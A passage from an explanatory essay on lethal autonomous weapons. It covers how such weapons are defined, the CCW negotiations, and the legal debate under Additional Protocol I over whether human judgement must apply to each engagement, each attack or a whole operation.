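# Human judgement over each attack or control by commanders: where the threshold lies for lethal autonomous weapons

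## Autonomous weapons, the chain of command and the disputed threshold

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces already field some, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles and munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar. Most governments accept that people must keep some judgement or control over force. They disagree about whether a person has to judge each strike, each attack (which may contain many strikes), or a whole operation that a commander authorises days or weeks before the weapon finds a target.

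### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is based on what the weapon does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, refers to a weapon's "critical functions". According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the ICRC originally listed four: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Most current definitions keep two, selecting a target and engaging it (applying force).

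The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape or radar emissions. The weapon compares those readings with a target profile, the set of sensor features that marks something as a target. A profile might combine the infrared signature, speed and direction of one type of military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore knows what kind of object it should hit, but not which one, or precisely when or where.

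The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area and dives onto the target it finds. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

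A remotely piloted drone may look much like an autonomous one in the air, but a human operator picks the target and decides to fire. Even if the drone could navigate entirely by itself, it would not be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, which excludes systems whose autonomy covers only navigation or locking on to a target that a person has already defined. A fixed gun is autonomous if it picks and fires at targets unaided. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, although the US Defense Department excludes them from its own policy.

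The researcher Heather Roff, whose work with Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 is central to this debate, separated movement from targeting in her database of 284 deployed weapon systems. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that she scored each system on about 20 capabilities, grouped under self-mobility, self-direction (which covers identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals and planning). Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any could set their own goals, so the autonomy at issue here is mostly narrow.

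Weapons that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous fall between the piloted drone and the Harpy. The official definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target the operator has chosen.

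The threshold then depends on what "select" means, which governments have not settled. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons. A decade ago, Roff complained that the American definition did not make clear whether "select" meant anything more than "detect".

The main forum for the question is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule. In November 2026 they extended their talks on autonomous weapons for two more years without deciding whether the result will be binding, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

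The treaty's expert group narrowed the meaning of "select" in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair recorded the group's understanding of its working description. If the personnel behind an attack have picked out a group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, then people have done the selecting. If they have named only a class of targets, and the system determines which objects within that class to strike, the system falls within the description. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A Harpy searching for any radar of a given type therefore falls within the description.

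### Who plans, authorises and carries out an attack

Military doctrine divides war into three levels. According to the U.S. Army's *Levels of War*, an older course text, national leaders and the most senior commanders use military force to reach national objectives at the strategic level, large headquarters plan and conduct campaigns at the operational level, and units fight the battles at the tactical level. The text assigns the tactical level to "corps and smaller units", so it includes both a general commanding a corps of tens of thousands of soldiers and a captain commanding a company of perhaps 100 to 200. A companion text, the U.S. Army's *Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, says that nobody can draw a precise line between the levels and treats them as a spectrum.

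Soldiers often use "engagement" for a small fight between units, but in the debate over autonomous weapons it means the application of force to one target. An attack, the unit used in the law of armed conflict, is an act of violence against the adversary and may contain several engagements. An operation is a set of attacks planned together towards a larger military aim. Operations are not confined to the operational level, and *FM 3-0* (2022), a U.S. Army manual on operations, uses the term "tactical operations" for those that take their context from the levels above.

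Even an ordinary strike involves decisions by many people. In Sari's account of NATO's targeting procedure, political guidance first determines which sets of targets the forces may consider. Staff then locate possible targets, gather information about each one and test the intelligence behind it. At the validation stage, they determine whether each target is a lawful military objective, then nominate and rank those that pass. Immediately before the strike, the tactical operators must confirm that the object they are about to hit is the validated target. The same criteria apply to targets that appear at short notice, but in a compressed sequence.

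Different people can plan, authorise and carry out an attack, sometimes at different levels of command. The ICRC assigns the legal duties to the commanders and combatants who "plan, decide upon or execute" attacks. American policy likewise covers those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon and those who operate it.

An autonomous weapon removes people from the end of this sequence but not the start. In Sari's analysis for the Lieber Institute, people decide before launch that a category of object is a lawful target, build the profile and set how confident a match must be. After launch, the machine establishes that a particular object fits the profile. Human decisions are therefore never wholly absent, as Roff accepts. She has cited what British defence officials call the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody expects to find that the aircraft has gone off to war on its own. For that reason she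 thinks it unhelpful to ask whether a human is "in the loop", because one always is. It matters more where in the loop that person is and how much they can know about the strike that follows.

### Two rival phrases

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 coined it and applied it to individual attacks. UNIDIR observed in 2014 that people were already using the phrase without saying what the control was over, and that it could refer to the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. These are different demands, since an army might have excellent control over a weapon that is reliable and switches off on command, while knowing little about a given attack. The looser usage persists. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, called for meaningful human control "over weapons systems" in its *Statement on Box V* (2026).

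The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that "commanders and operators" can exercise such judgement. "Levels" here means degrees of judgement, not the tactical, operational and strategic levels. The wording dates from the first version of the directive, in 2012, and the think tank CNAS (2023) calls it a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. The standard does not clearly define what counts as appropriate, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

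Neither "meaningful" human control nor "appropriate" human judgement rules anything out until a threshold is set, and the wording alone does not establish that the first is stricter. A government could hold that judgement is "appropriate" only when a person approves every strike, or that control is "meaningful" when a general signs an order once a month.

### Four places to put the threshold

Per-engagement approval, the most demanding candidate, requires a person to approve force against each target before the weapon applies it. UNIDIR describes one view of human control that matches this, in which an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision, including whether to attack a given target. But a weapon that has to wait for such approval is not autonomous in the sense defined above, so requiring per-engagement approval in all circumstances would in effect ban any use of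 autonomous weapons.

Per-attack judgement is a less demanding standard. A tactical commander must make the legal judgements for each attack, but the weapon may then carry out several engagements without further approval. Roff told Conn that a human commander has a moral obligation to take precautions and weigh proportionality (whether the expected civilian harm is excessive) "in each attack", and that the weapon cannot do this on the commander's behalf. The weapon's freedom under this standard depends on how many engagements the law counts as part of one attack, which is far from obvious when a weapon searches for hours.

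Alternatively, a higher commander might authorise an entire operation in advance, fixing the types of target, the area, the period and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use force). Officers nearer the fighting would then not have to make a fresh judgement about each attack. Türkiye's delegate took a position compatible with this in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said that the draft permits autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being" and should not be read as requiring constant direct control. The statement specifies neither a rank nor a time limit, so it could apply to a captain's order given an hour earlier or a general's given a month earlier.

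The last candidate spreads control over design, testing, planning and use, rather than relying on a single decision. Engineers make the weapon predictable, testers find out where it fails, planners restrict where it goes, and users activate it within those limits. Some participants told the UN talks years ago that this could be enough, but negotiators more often treat it as an addition to other requirements. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the CCW's expert group was working from in December 2025, calls for human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of the weapon in one paragraph, and for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of autonomous engagements in another. Life-cycle control is a rival threshold only for those who believe that good design and testing can replace a commander's judgement about a particular use.

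"Commander-level control" is ambiguous, and much of the dispute comes from that ambiguity. It can mean that a tactical commander judges each attack, or that a higher commander authorises an operation from which the attacks follow. An official who says that commanders will always remain in control may not disagree with Roff, if the official means a captain about to launch. If the official means a distant headquarters, the position is different, unless a whole operation can count as one attack. The American directive does not settle the matter, because "commanders and operators" covers every rank. Asking whether the commander is "tactical" helps only a little, because the label can apply to anyone from a captain to the general in charge of a corps. It is more useful to ask whether the officer is judging one attack or all the attacks of the coming weeks.

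### An invented example

Suppose a company commander launches 40 loitering munitions that search an area of 100 square kilometres for six hours. They strike any vehicle that matches the target profile for one type of radar, and no person approves the individual strikes.

In a second version, the weapons and the target profile are the same, but a higher headquarters authorises such searches across a whole province for 30 days.

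## What counts as one attack, and what the law asks of those who decide on it

The main treaty rules on how armed forces may attack are in Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines an attack. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but some of the Protocol's rules, including the duty to verify targets, also bind states as customary law. Most of these rules apply to "an attack", so the meaning of "human judgement over each attack" depends on where one attack ends and the next begins.

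### The definition in Article 49

Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A crew that shoots down an incoming missile to defend its ship is therefore carrying out an attack, but a crew that only photographs enemy positions is not. The definition does not specify a number of targets, a distance between them or a length of time, so it covers both a soldier firing one bullet and 60 aircraft bombing a port throughout the night.

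When a weapon can strike several times after activation, the ICRC counts each selection and engagement of a specific person or object as one attack, even if the weapon hits that target several times at once. It considers that every such attack begins when a person activates the weapon, not when an object triggers it. Its main reason is that humans must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can only make them before activation. It also points to the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, rather than when it explodes.

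*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites several writers who draw the line elsewhere. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik attributes much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are lawful to different ideas of how much an attack covers. Kwik thinks the narrowest idea, that each firing is a separate attack, would essentially rule out autonomous systems. Diego Mauri holds that a weapon attacks only when it releases force against a selected target. Researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, say an attack might begin when someone activates the system, when the system identifies a potential target, or when it selects that target for the use of force.

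How many attacks there are and when each one begins are separate questions. The ICRC takes a narrow view of what counts as one attack but holds that an attack begins early, so on its view a commander can begin 40 attacks with a single order. A narrow view rules out autonomous weapons only if a person must also judge each attack at about the time the weapon strikes.

The Protocol's wording gives some support to a broader count. Article 57 requires those who plan "an attack" to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which suggests that one attack can have several objectives. An ICRC draft from 1958, which Sari quotes, referred to "the objective, or objectives", so its drafters had evidently thought of both cases. But under the same wording, an attacker who merges several engagements into one attack must still verify every objective.

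### Military advantage from the attack "as a whole"

Governments have argued about the size of an attack mostly when discussing proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The result can depend on whether the attacker counts the advantage from one strike or from the larger action it is part of.

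When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the advantage means the one anticipated from the attack considered "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The ICRC lists nine other states with the same position: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Spain. The US Defense Department's law of war manual also adopts this position.

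Suppose an air force bombs a coastal radar to draw defenders away from a landing 100 kilometres down the coast. Destroying the radar is worth little in itself, so three expected civilian deaths might be excessive if the strike is judged alone. They might not be if it is judged as part of the landing, because it may then be worth a great deal.

The declarations concern only one side of the comparison, the military advantage. They do not provide that a group of targets counts as one target for the purpose of verification. They also set no upper limit on the size of an attack, so a government could be tempted to treat a whole campaign as "the attack", and almost any single strike would then look worthwhile.

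The ICRC accepts the idea within limits. An attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and whether several strikes by an autonomous weapon belong to the same attack depends on how they relate to one another. In its example, a belligerent launches loitering munitions against enemy radars as part of a complex air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. When weighing each expected strike, the belligerent may consider what that strike contributes to defeating the system. If the strikes are not related in this way, the belligerent must weigh the advantage of each one separately. A general wish to weaken the enemy would presumably not be enough, since it would link every strike in a war.

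### Separate targets in a populated area

Article 51(5)(a) also restricts merging, by prohibiting bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" as a single military objective when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. The drafters were thinking of the area bombing of the Second World War, when air forces treated whole cities as targets because they contained factories and railways.

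If a town has a barracks, a fuel depot and a rail yard, each two kilometres from the next, an attacker may strike all three on the same night and, under the British declaration, may consider what the three strikes achieve together. But the attacker may not shell the entire town as though it were one military site. The rule gives no distance at which objectives become "clearly separated", and it does not apply where there is no concentration of civilians, as in open desert.

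A munition that finds and hits each target individually would not normally break this rule, because it does not treat the ground between the targets as a target. The rule still matters for autonomous weapons that search an area, because drawing a box on a map and calling everything that follows "one attack" does not make the contents of the box a single military objective. The 1996 protocol is a precedent, because in it states extended the ban on area bombardment to mines.

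### Who has to take the precautions

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. The duty is continuous and covers more than attacks. It applies to a headquarters planning a month of operations as much as to the crew that launches a munition. But it is too general to settle whether a person must examine each target.

The more specific duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States disagreed about who these people were. According to Sari, Switzerland and Austria said at the conference that negotiated the Protocol that the obligations could realistically concern only the higher levels of command. Switzerland entered a reservation to that effect in 1982 but withdrew it in 2005. Under the British military manual, whose view Sari considers dominant today, responsibility ranges from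 commanders-in-chief and their staffs to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether a person has any discretion in how the attack takes place.

Under this test, several people can owe the same duty. An officer at headquarters who chooses a class of target and a search area is planning the attack, and a company commander who chooses when and where to launch is deciding on it. The article therefore does not reserve legal judgement for a particular rank, although Roff and Moyes argue separately that attacks belong to the tactical level.

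The duties also extend only to what is feasible, which states generally take to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An earlier draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had properly identified their targets, but the United Kingdom objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on feasibility. An attacker who makes an honest mistake after doing everything feasible has not broken the rule.

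### Verifying a class of targets and verifying one object

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military ones and that the Protocol does not otherwise protect them. An army can establish in advance that a certain type of mobile rocket launcher is a military objective, but this does not establish that an object a sensor later detects is such a launcher and not a lorry. Sari reads the duty as applying to the specific object, so knowledge about the class meets only part of it.

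He divides verification into four components. The attacker gathers information about the possible target and its situation, assesses how reliable that information is, and applies the legal definition of a military objective to the facts, which he calls legal characterisation. The last component, individuation, is confirming that the weapon will hit the object the attacker has assessed.

Court decisions support his view that a class is not enough. In the *Strugar* case, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal looked for credible intelligence to support treating the specific target as military and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the tribunal's appeals chamber ruled that the character of a zone could not establish that attacks within it were lawful, and required a case-by-case assessment. These decisions would make it difficult to defend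 a strike by saying that enemy vehicles were common in the area. But both cases concerned people who had chosen what to shell, so they do not settle whether a person must make the final check or a sensor may do so.

NATO's targeting procedure, which Sari describes as narrowing the candidates in stages, spreads the four components over time. When lawyers and staff validate a target, they validate a description in a folder, possibly weeks before the strike. Only the operators' final check connects that description to a real object. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state explicitly that putting a person or object on an approved list does not complete the duty. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved away.

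Sari concludes that an attacker cannot fully discharge the duty of target verification when someone activates an autonomous weapon. The operator completes the legal characterisation of the target category beforehand, but individuation has to wait because there is not yet a particular object to identify. A system that selects its own targets must carry out the individuation itself.

Sari does not conclude from this that a human must approve each strike. He finds nothing in Article 57(2)(a)(i) that reserves verification to humans. He argues that in some circumstances armed forces may delegate all four components to a machine, provided that it can verify targets above the threshold of doubt and that the military benefit of relying on it outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. Other things being equal, the duty to verify requires human involvement if people could feasibly verify targets themselves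 and with more confidence. The legal obligations remain with humans whichever tasks the machine performs.

How much of the verification a machine takes over depends on the weapon. In Sari's comparison of two weapons, the Harpy takes over a fairly modest share, because it confirms its target by the same feature that defines the target category, a hostile radar emission, and strikes at once.

His other case is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In its standard use, the operator assigns a target to each weapon. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranks what it finds and divides the attack among the targets. It would recognise them by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and would have to track a chosen vehicle until impact.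 Sari adds that if such a system adjusted its own target profiles or certainty thresholds, the distinction between applying a legal characterisation and making a new one would become less clear.

### Can a machine carry out a legal duty?

The ICRC disagrees with Sari about what humans may delegate to machines. It allows machines to carry out technical tasks but holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. Since they cannot assess a specific object before it appears, the ICRC requires them, when they activate the weapon, to assess every strike it could make across the whole area and for as long as it is active. They must also allow for any relevant change they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on targets, area and duration.

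Sari thinks this position is inconsistent. If humans must complete every legal determination before activation, and one part of verification is impossible at that stage, then no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. In Sari's view, the ICRC and those states must therefore give up the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments.

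Verification is a duty of effort, so the ICRC could reply that a commander who restricts a weapon to an area where only enemy radars could trigger it has arguably done everything feasible to verify each object it might hit. The munition's final matching of a signal to a target profile would then be a technical step, like the action of a fuse. Sari answers that nobody can cleanly separate the technical from the legal here, because matching a signal to a profile at a set level of confidence is part of verification.

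Which of them is more persuasive depends on the target. For a warship or an air-defence radar, the match follows closely from a legal judgement that people have already made, and the ICRC's approach seems workable. It is much less workable for a civilian truck that enemy troops have borrowed. The ICRC itself points out that such a truck is a military objective only while the troops are using it, and that trucks of the same shape may be carrying families away from the fighting. People could not determine in advance which trucks are military objectives, and current sensors may not be able to distinguish them.

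A further difficulty for Sari's approach is doubt about whether a target is lawful, since governments disagree about how certain an attacker must be. In his survey, a target gets the benefit of the doubt under the British manual only when the doubt is substantial, Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief, which excludes mere speculation. Sari favours a standard that varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. But a weapon usually has a confidence threshold set before launch. If the right level of certainty differs between an empty field and a village street, the operator has to set the threshold for the worst case or give the system a way to tell them apart.

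### Choosing a weapon, weighing the harm and stopping the attack

The remaining duties in Article 57 also require both advance knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. Attackers must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Much of this can be done before launch, when a commander can compare warheads, check which objects each weapon's sensors tend to confuse, and prefer a munition that the crew can recall. According to the ICRC, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. A weapon that works too fast for anyone to intervene may therefore be the wrong choice if a slower one would do. Sari replies that the attacker cannot complete this duty in advance either, because the harm to be minimised depends on which object the weapon selects.

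The same disagreement applies to proportionality. Those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive civilian harm. The ICRC wants the user to assess this for every possible strike when activating the weapon. Sari argues that the rule does not even apply until there is a specific military objective, because without one nobody can know the expected harm or the military advantage. Two identical radars belong to the same class of target, but the expected civilian harm is much greater if one is beside a clinic than if it is in an empty valley.

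He describes three ways of dealing with this. The weapon could send information back to people who make the assessment, which would slow it down. It could make the assessment itself, although almost everyone agrees that current systems cannot make the value judgements involved. Or its designers could program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which avoids the difficult comparison. Breaking off is technically the easiest option, but it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. It may also be harder to apply to civilian property than to people, because in a built-up area almost any explosion threatens a building or a parked car.

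When an attacker can choose between several objectives that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to select the one whose destruction is likely to endanger civilians least. If an autonomous weapon ranks targets that it has found, no one can make this comparison before launch, except by giving general instructions about what to prefer.

The duty in Article 57(2)(b) fits least well with judgement made in advance. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Sari notes that the negotiating texts treated this stage separately because earlier observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might change after planning. The ICRC concludes from this duty that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

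New facts become apparent only if a person or sensor can notice them. An army that launched a munition and then cut all contact would rarely learn of a reason to stop. The duties to take constant care and to choose suitable means both count against treating such ignorance as an excuse. In the ICRC's view, users must be able to monitor and deactivate an autonomous weapon in good time, and a weapon that does not allow this must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself. However, a timer that ends the search after six hours would not protect a school bus that arrives in the second hour.

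### Wood's argument that distinction governs attacks

Nathan Wood, who works on the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, focuses on the decision to use the weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) responds to critics who say that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at lawful targets. Wood argues that it regulates attacks and the people who carry them out, and that no rule requires the weapon itself to distinguish between targets. Using a bomb can be lawful, for example, even though a bomb cannot make that distinction.

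Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with an office building next door. Between five and ten civilians usually work in the centre, and he supposes that it is important enough for up to 20 civilian deaths to be proportionate. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the centre. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and an expected three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood thinks that using the drone would be lawful and that choosing the bomb would be illegal, because the drone would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians.

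The obvious objection is that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near the target, while the drone selects individual civilians and shoots them. Wood answers that an attack is an act of violence, and only agents can act. The drone merely "executes processes" for the person who deployed it, as an artillery shell follows its path. In both cases, whoever deployed the weapon aimed at the command centre. He argues that any violation must lie in the human decision.

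This is a good reply to the claim that imperfect recognition makes a weapon unlawful in every use. It is less convincing about the civilians in the command centre, because it depends on treating the whole assault as one attack with the building as its objective. On the ICRC's count, each person the drone selects is the object of a separate attack, and the commander expects three to five of them to be civilians. The fact that only humans can act does not show which count is right, because one human decision can direct force at a single building or at a succession of people inside it.

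In his example, the commander also knows which building is the target, which is not the case in many uses of autonomous weapons. Article 51(4)(a) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and that rule is easier to satisfy when attacking a known command centre than when searching for vehicles whose positions and number nobody knows. The comparison with artillery also weakens, because a shell lands soon after it leaves the gun, whereas a loitering munition may search for hours while civilians move around below it.

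Wood does not claim that every deployment would be lawful. An anti-tank weapon may misidentify construction machinery as armour, and an anti-radiation missile may home in on a civilian radar station. He says commanders must know about such limitations and judge each deployment accordingly. He also says a weapon without limits on time and area could present grave risks. He relies on the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time of the decision.

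Wood and the ICRC disagree about autonomous weapons in general, but both concentrate on what a person knows and decides at the moment of launch. Sari, by contrast, holds that some of what the law requires must be done after launch. If he is right, a careful decision at launch is necessary but does not complete the precautions, and someone must also show that whatever a human or machine does afterwards is good enough.

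### Counting the attacks in the invented example

The company commander in the invented example launches 40 loitering munitions for six hours over 100 square kilometres, against vehicles carrying one type of radar. The number of attacks could be anywhere from zero to 40, depending on how "attack" is defined and on what the munitions find.

| Reading | Attacks | When they begin | What someone must know, and when |
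|---|---|---|---|
| Each engagement is an attack, starting at activation (ICRC) | Up to 40 | All at launch | At launch: that any vehicle able to trigger a strike, anywhere in the area during the six hours, would be a lawful target, and that the harm from each strike would be proportionate |
| Each engagement is an attack, starting when a munition selects a vehicle | Up to 40 | At different times over six hours | At each selection: what the vehicle is and who is near it |
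| The whole launch is one attack | One | At launch | Everything needed to verify each vehicle, plus the total expected harm, the total advantage and how the strikes contribute to a common aim |

Each munition can explode only once, so there can be at most 40 attacks. If two munitions hit the same vehicle at once, the ICRC's wording suggests that this is a single attack. If the enemy has only 11 such radars in the area, the commander may have carried out 11 attacks without knowing the number beforehand.

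Under the narrow count with an early start, the commander has to consider what the munitions might encounter. It would help to know that no civilian vehicle in the area carries a similar radar, that the enemy does not park these vehicles beside homes, and that no civilian convoy is due to cross the area before evening. If the commander cannot establish such things for a town that covers a small part of the area, the obvious precaution is to exclude the town from the search. If the attack instead starts at the moment of selection, nobody has the relevant facts at launch. Someone would have to receive live information from the munitions or rely on the munitions' own checks, as Sari would allow under his conditions.

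The broad count makes the advantage easier to justify if the radars form one air-defence network and the commander wants to open a corridor for aircraft. It also makes the total risk of error harder to overlook. Suppose that every match has a 98% chance of being correct, that errors are independent and that all 40 munitions strike something. Each strike looks reliable on its own, but the whole launch would produce an average of 0.8 wrong strikes, with about a 55% chance of at least one. Counting the attacks differently doesn't change that risk, but an officer who considered the strikes one at a time could miss it.

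Under every reading, the timing of a strike affects whether it is proportionate. If the aircraft pass through the corridor in the third hour, destroying a radar in the sixth may offer much less military advantage than destroying an identical one in the first. The expected harm to people living beside it has not fallen, so a strike that would have been proportionate in the first hour could be excessive in the sixth. The commander would have to either foresee this at launch or be able to recall the remaining munitions.

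In the second version of the example, a higher headquarters authorises such searches across a province for 30 days. This is more naturally called an operation containing many attacks than one attack, even though the order has a boundary and an end date. Radars that the munitions destroy on the third day and the twenty-fifth may belong to different units and serve different enemy plans, in which case the strikes would lack the relationship that the ICRC looks for.

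The officers at headquarters would still have duties under Article 57, because they are planning those attacks. So would any officers below them with discretion over when and where to launch. Back-to-back six-hour searches would mean 120 launches in 30 days. On the ICRC's reading, whoever activates the munitions must make a fresh assessment each time, and the order from the first day is not a sufficient precaution by itself.

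## Roff and Moyes's argument for human judgement over each attack

The main argument that people must judge each attack comes from the organisation Article 36 and from a 2016 paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack may include several targets, so they do not call for a person to approve every strike. But they hold that somebody must make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level, and that an order from a higher headquarters cannot replace that judgement.

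### Article 36's call for control over "individual attacks"

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note describes an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. It considered this legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles.

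The promise did not clearly exclude such an aircraft, because somebody would still choose the search area and type of target, and a government could call that human control. Article 36 replied that setting some parameters for a mission is "clearly not sufficient", since nobody envisages a weapon that operates without them.

It called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon, and the reason for treating any specific object as a target. A human operator has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome.

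Article 36 recognised from the start that an attack may include several target objects. In its view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that need "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". By this test, the number of times a weapon fires matters less than whether the circumstances call for a new judgement.

For the CCW meeting of November 2013, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) asked governments what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. It set aside two extremes. The first was a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting to anyone, which no state was likely to defend. The second was a weapon whose operator presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else, because that person is not meaningfully in control.

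Article 36's example of an intermediate case was the sensor-fused artillery shell, such as the SMArt 155. A commander sets the search area shortly before firing but doesn't choose the specific vehicle to hit. The shell's sensors look for a feature such as the engine heat of a combat vehicle, and it strikes the first object that matches. Article 36 thought a commander should be able to know what else is at risk in the area if it is small and fixed and the time is short. It also warned that a tractor or a school bus could match the profile, and that claims of better sensors might lead armies to let weapons operate over ever larger areas for longer periods.

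Article 36 considered human control implicit in existing law but acknowledged that no rule explicitly requires it over every attack. Article 36 (2014) therefore asked states to make such control an explicit legal requirement.

### The argument of the 2016 paper

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, developed this position for delegates to the CCW. Moyes explained the legal reasoning more fully in a companion paper for Article 36, *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). Their argument has four premises:

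1. The law of armed conflict addresses human beings. Machines do not apply legal rules.
2. The law requires human beings to use their judgement attack by attack.
3. An attack is a unit of tactical action, distinct from operational or strategic planning.
4. A commander knows less about the context as an attack extends over a wider area and a longer time.

Roff and Moyes conclude from these premises that an order given at the operational or strategic level cannot by itself amount to control over the attacks that follow. They also conclude that an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to and makes a legal judgement about the new attack.

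Moyes bases the legal part of the argument on the Protocol's rules on specific military objectives, proportionality and cancelling attacks. He adds that an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. He concludes that people must make a legal determination about a specific objective in those circumstances. He calls the claim that programmers can build this capacity into the machine "an abrogation of human legal agency".

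A weapon that never mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher would still fail Moyes's test if nobody had judged the attack, so the argument does not depend on autonomous weapons being inaccurate. The test still allows a machine to select targets within an attack. Moyes says that when a weapon strikes a heat pattern typical of armoured vehicles, it is carrying out a process that the commander anticipated when assessing whether the planned attack was lawful. The commander need not know which of the vehicles it will hit.

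Moyes also argues for making the judgement at the tactical level, because if commanders assessed only large operations, an operation might be permissible overall and still contain individual actions that break the law. Suppose an operation of 50 strikes will open the road to a besieged city and is expected to kill ten civilians. The operation as a whole may be proportionate even if one strike would kill six of those civilians to destroy an empty lorry. Someone who assessed only the whole operation might never notice that strike.

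The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch also called for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, published the same month. The clinic held that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. Roff and Moyes treated the exact threshold as a political choice for governments to negotiate.

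### How autonomy could stretch the word "attack"

Roff and Moyes think it is not enough for governments to say that autonomous weapons must comply with the law. They fear that the weapons will change how people interpret the law.

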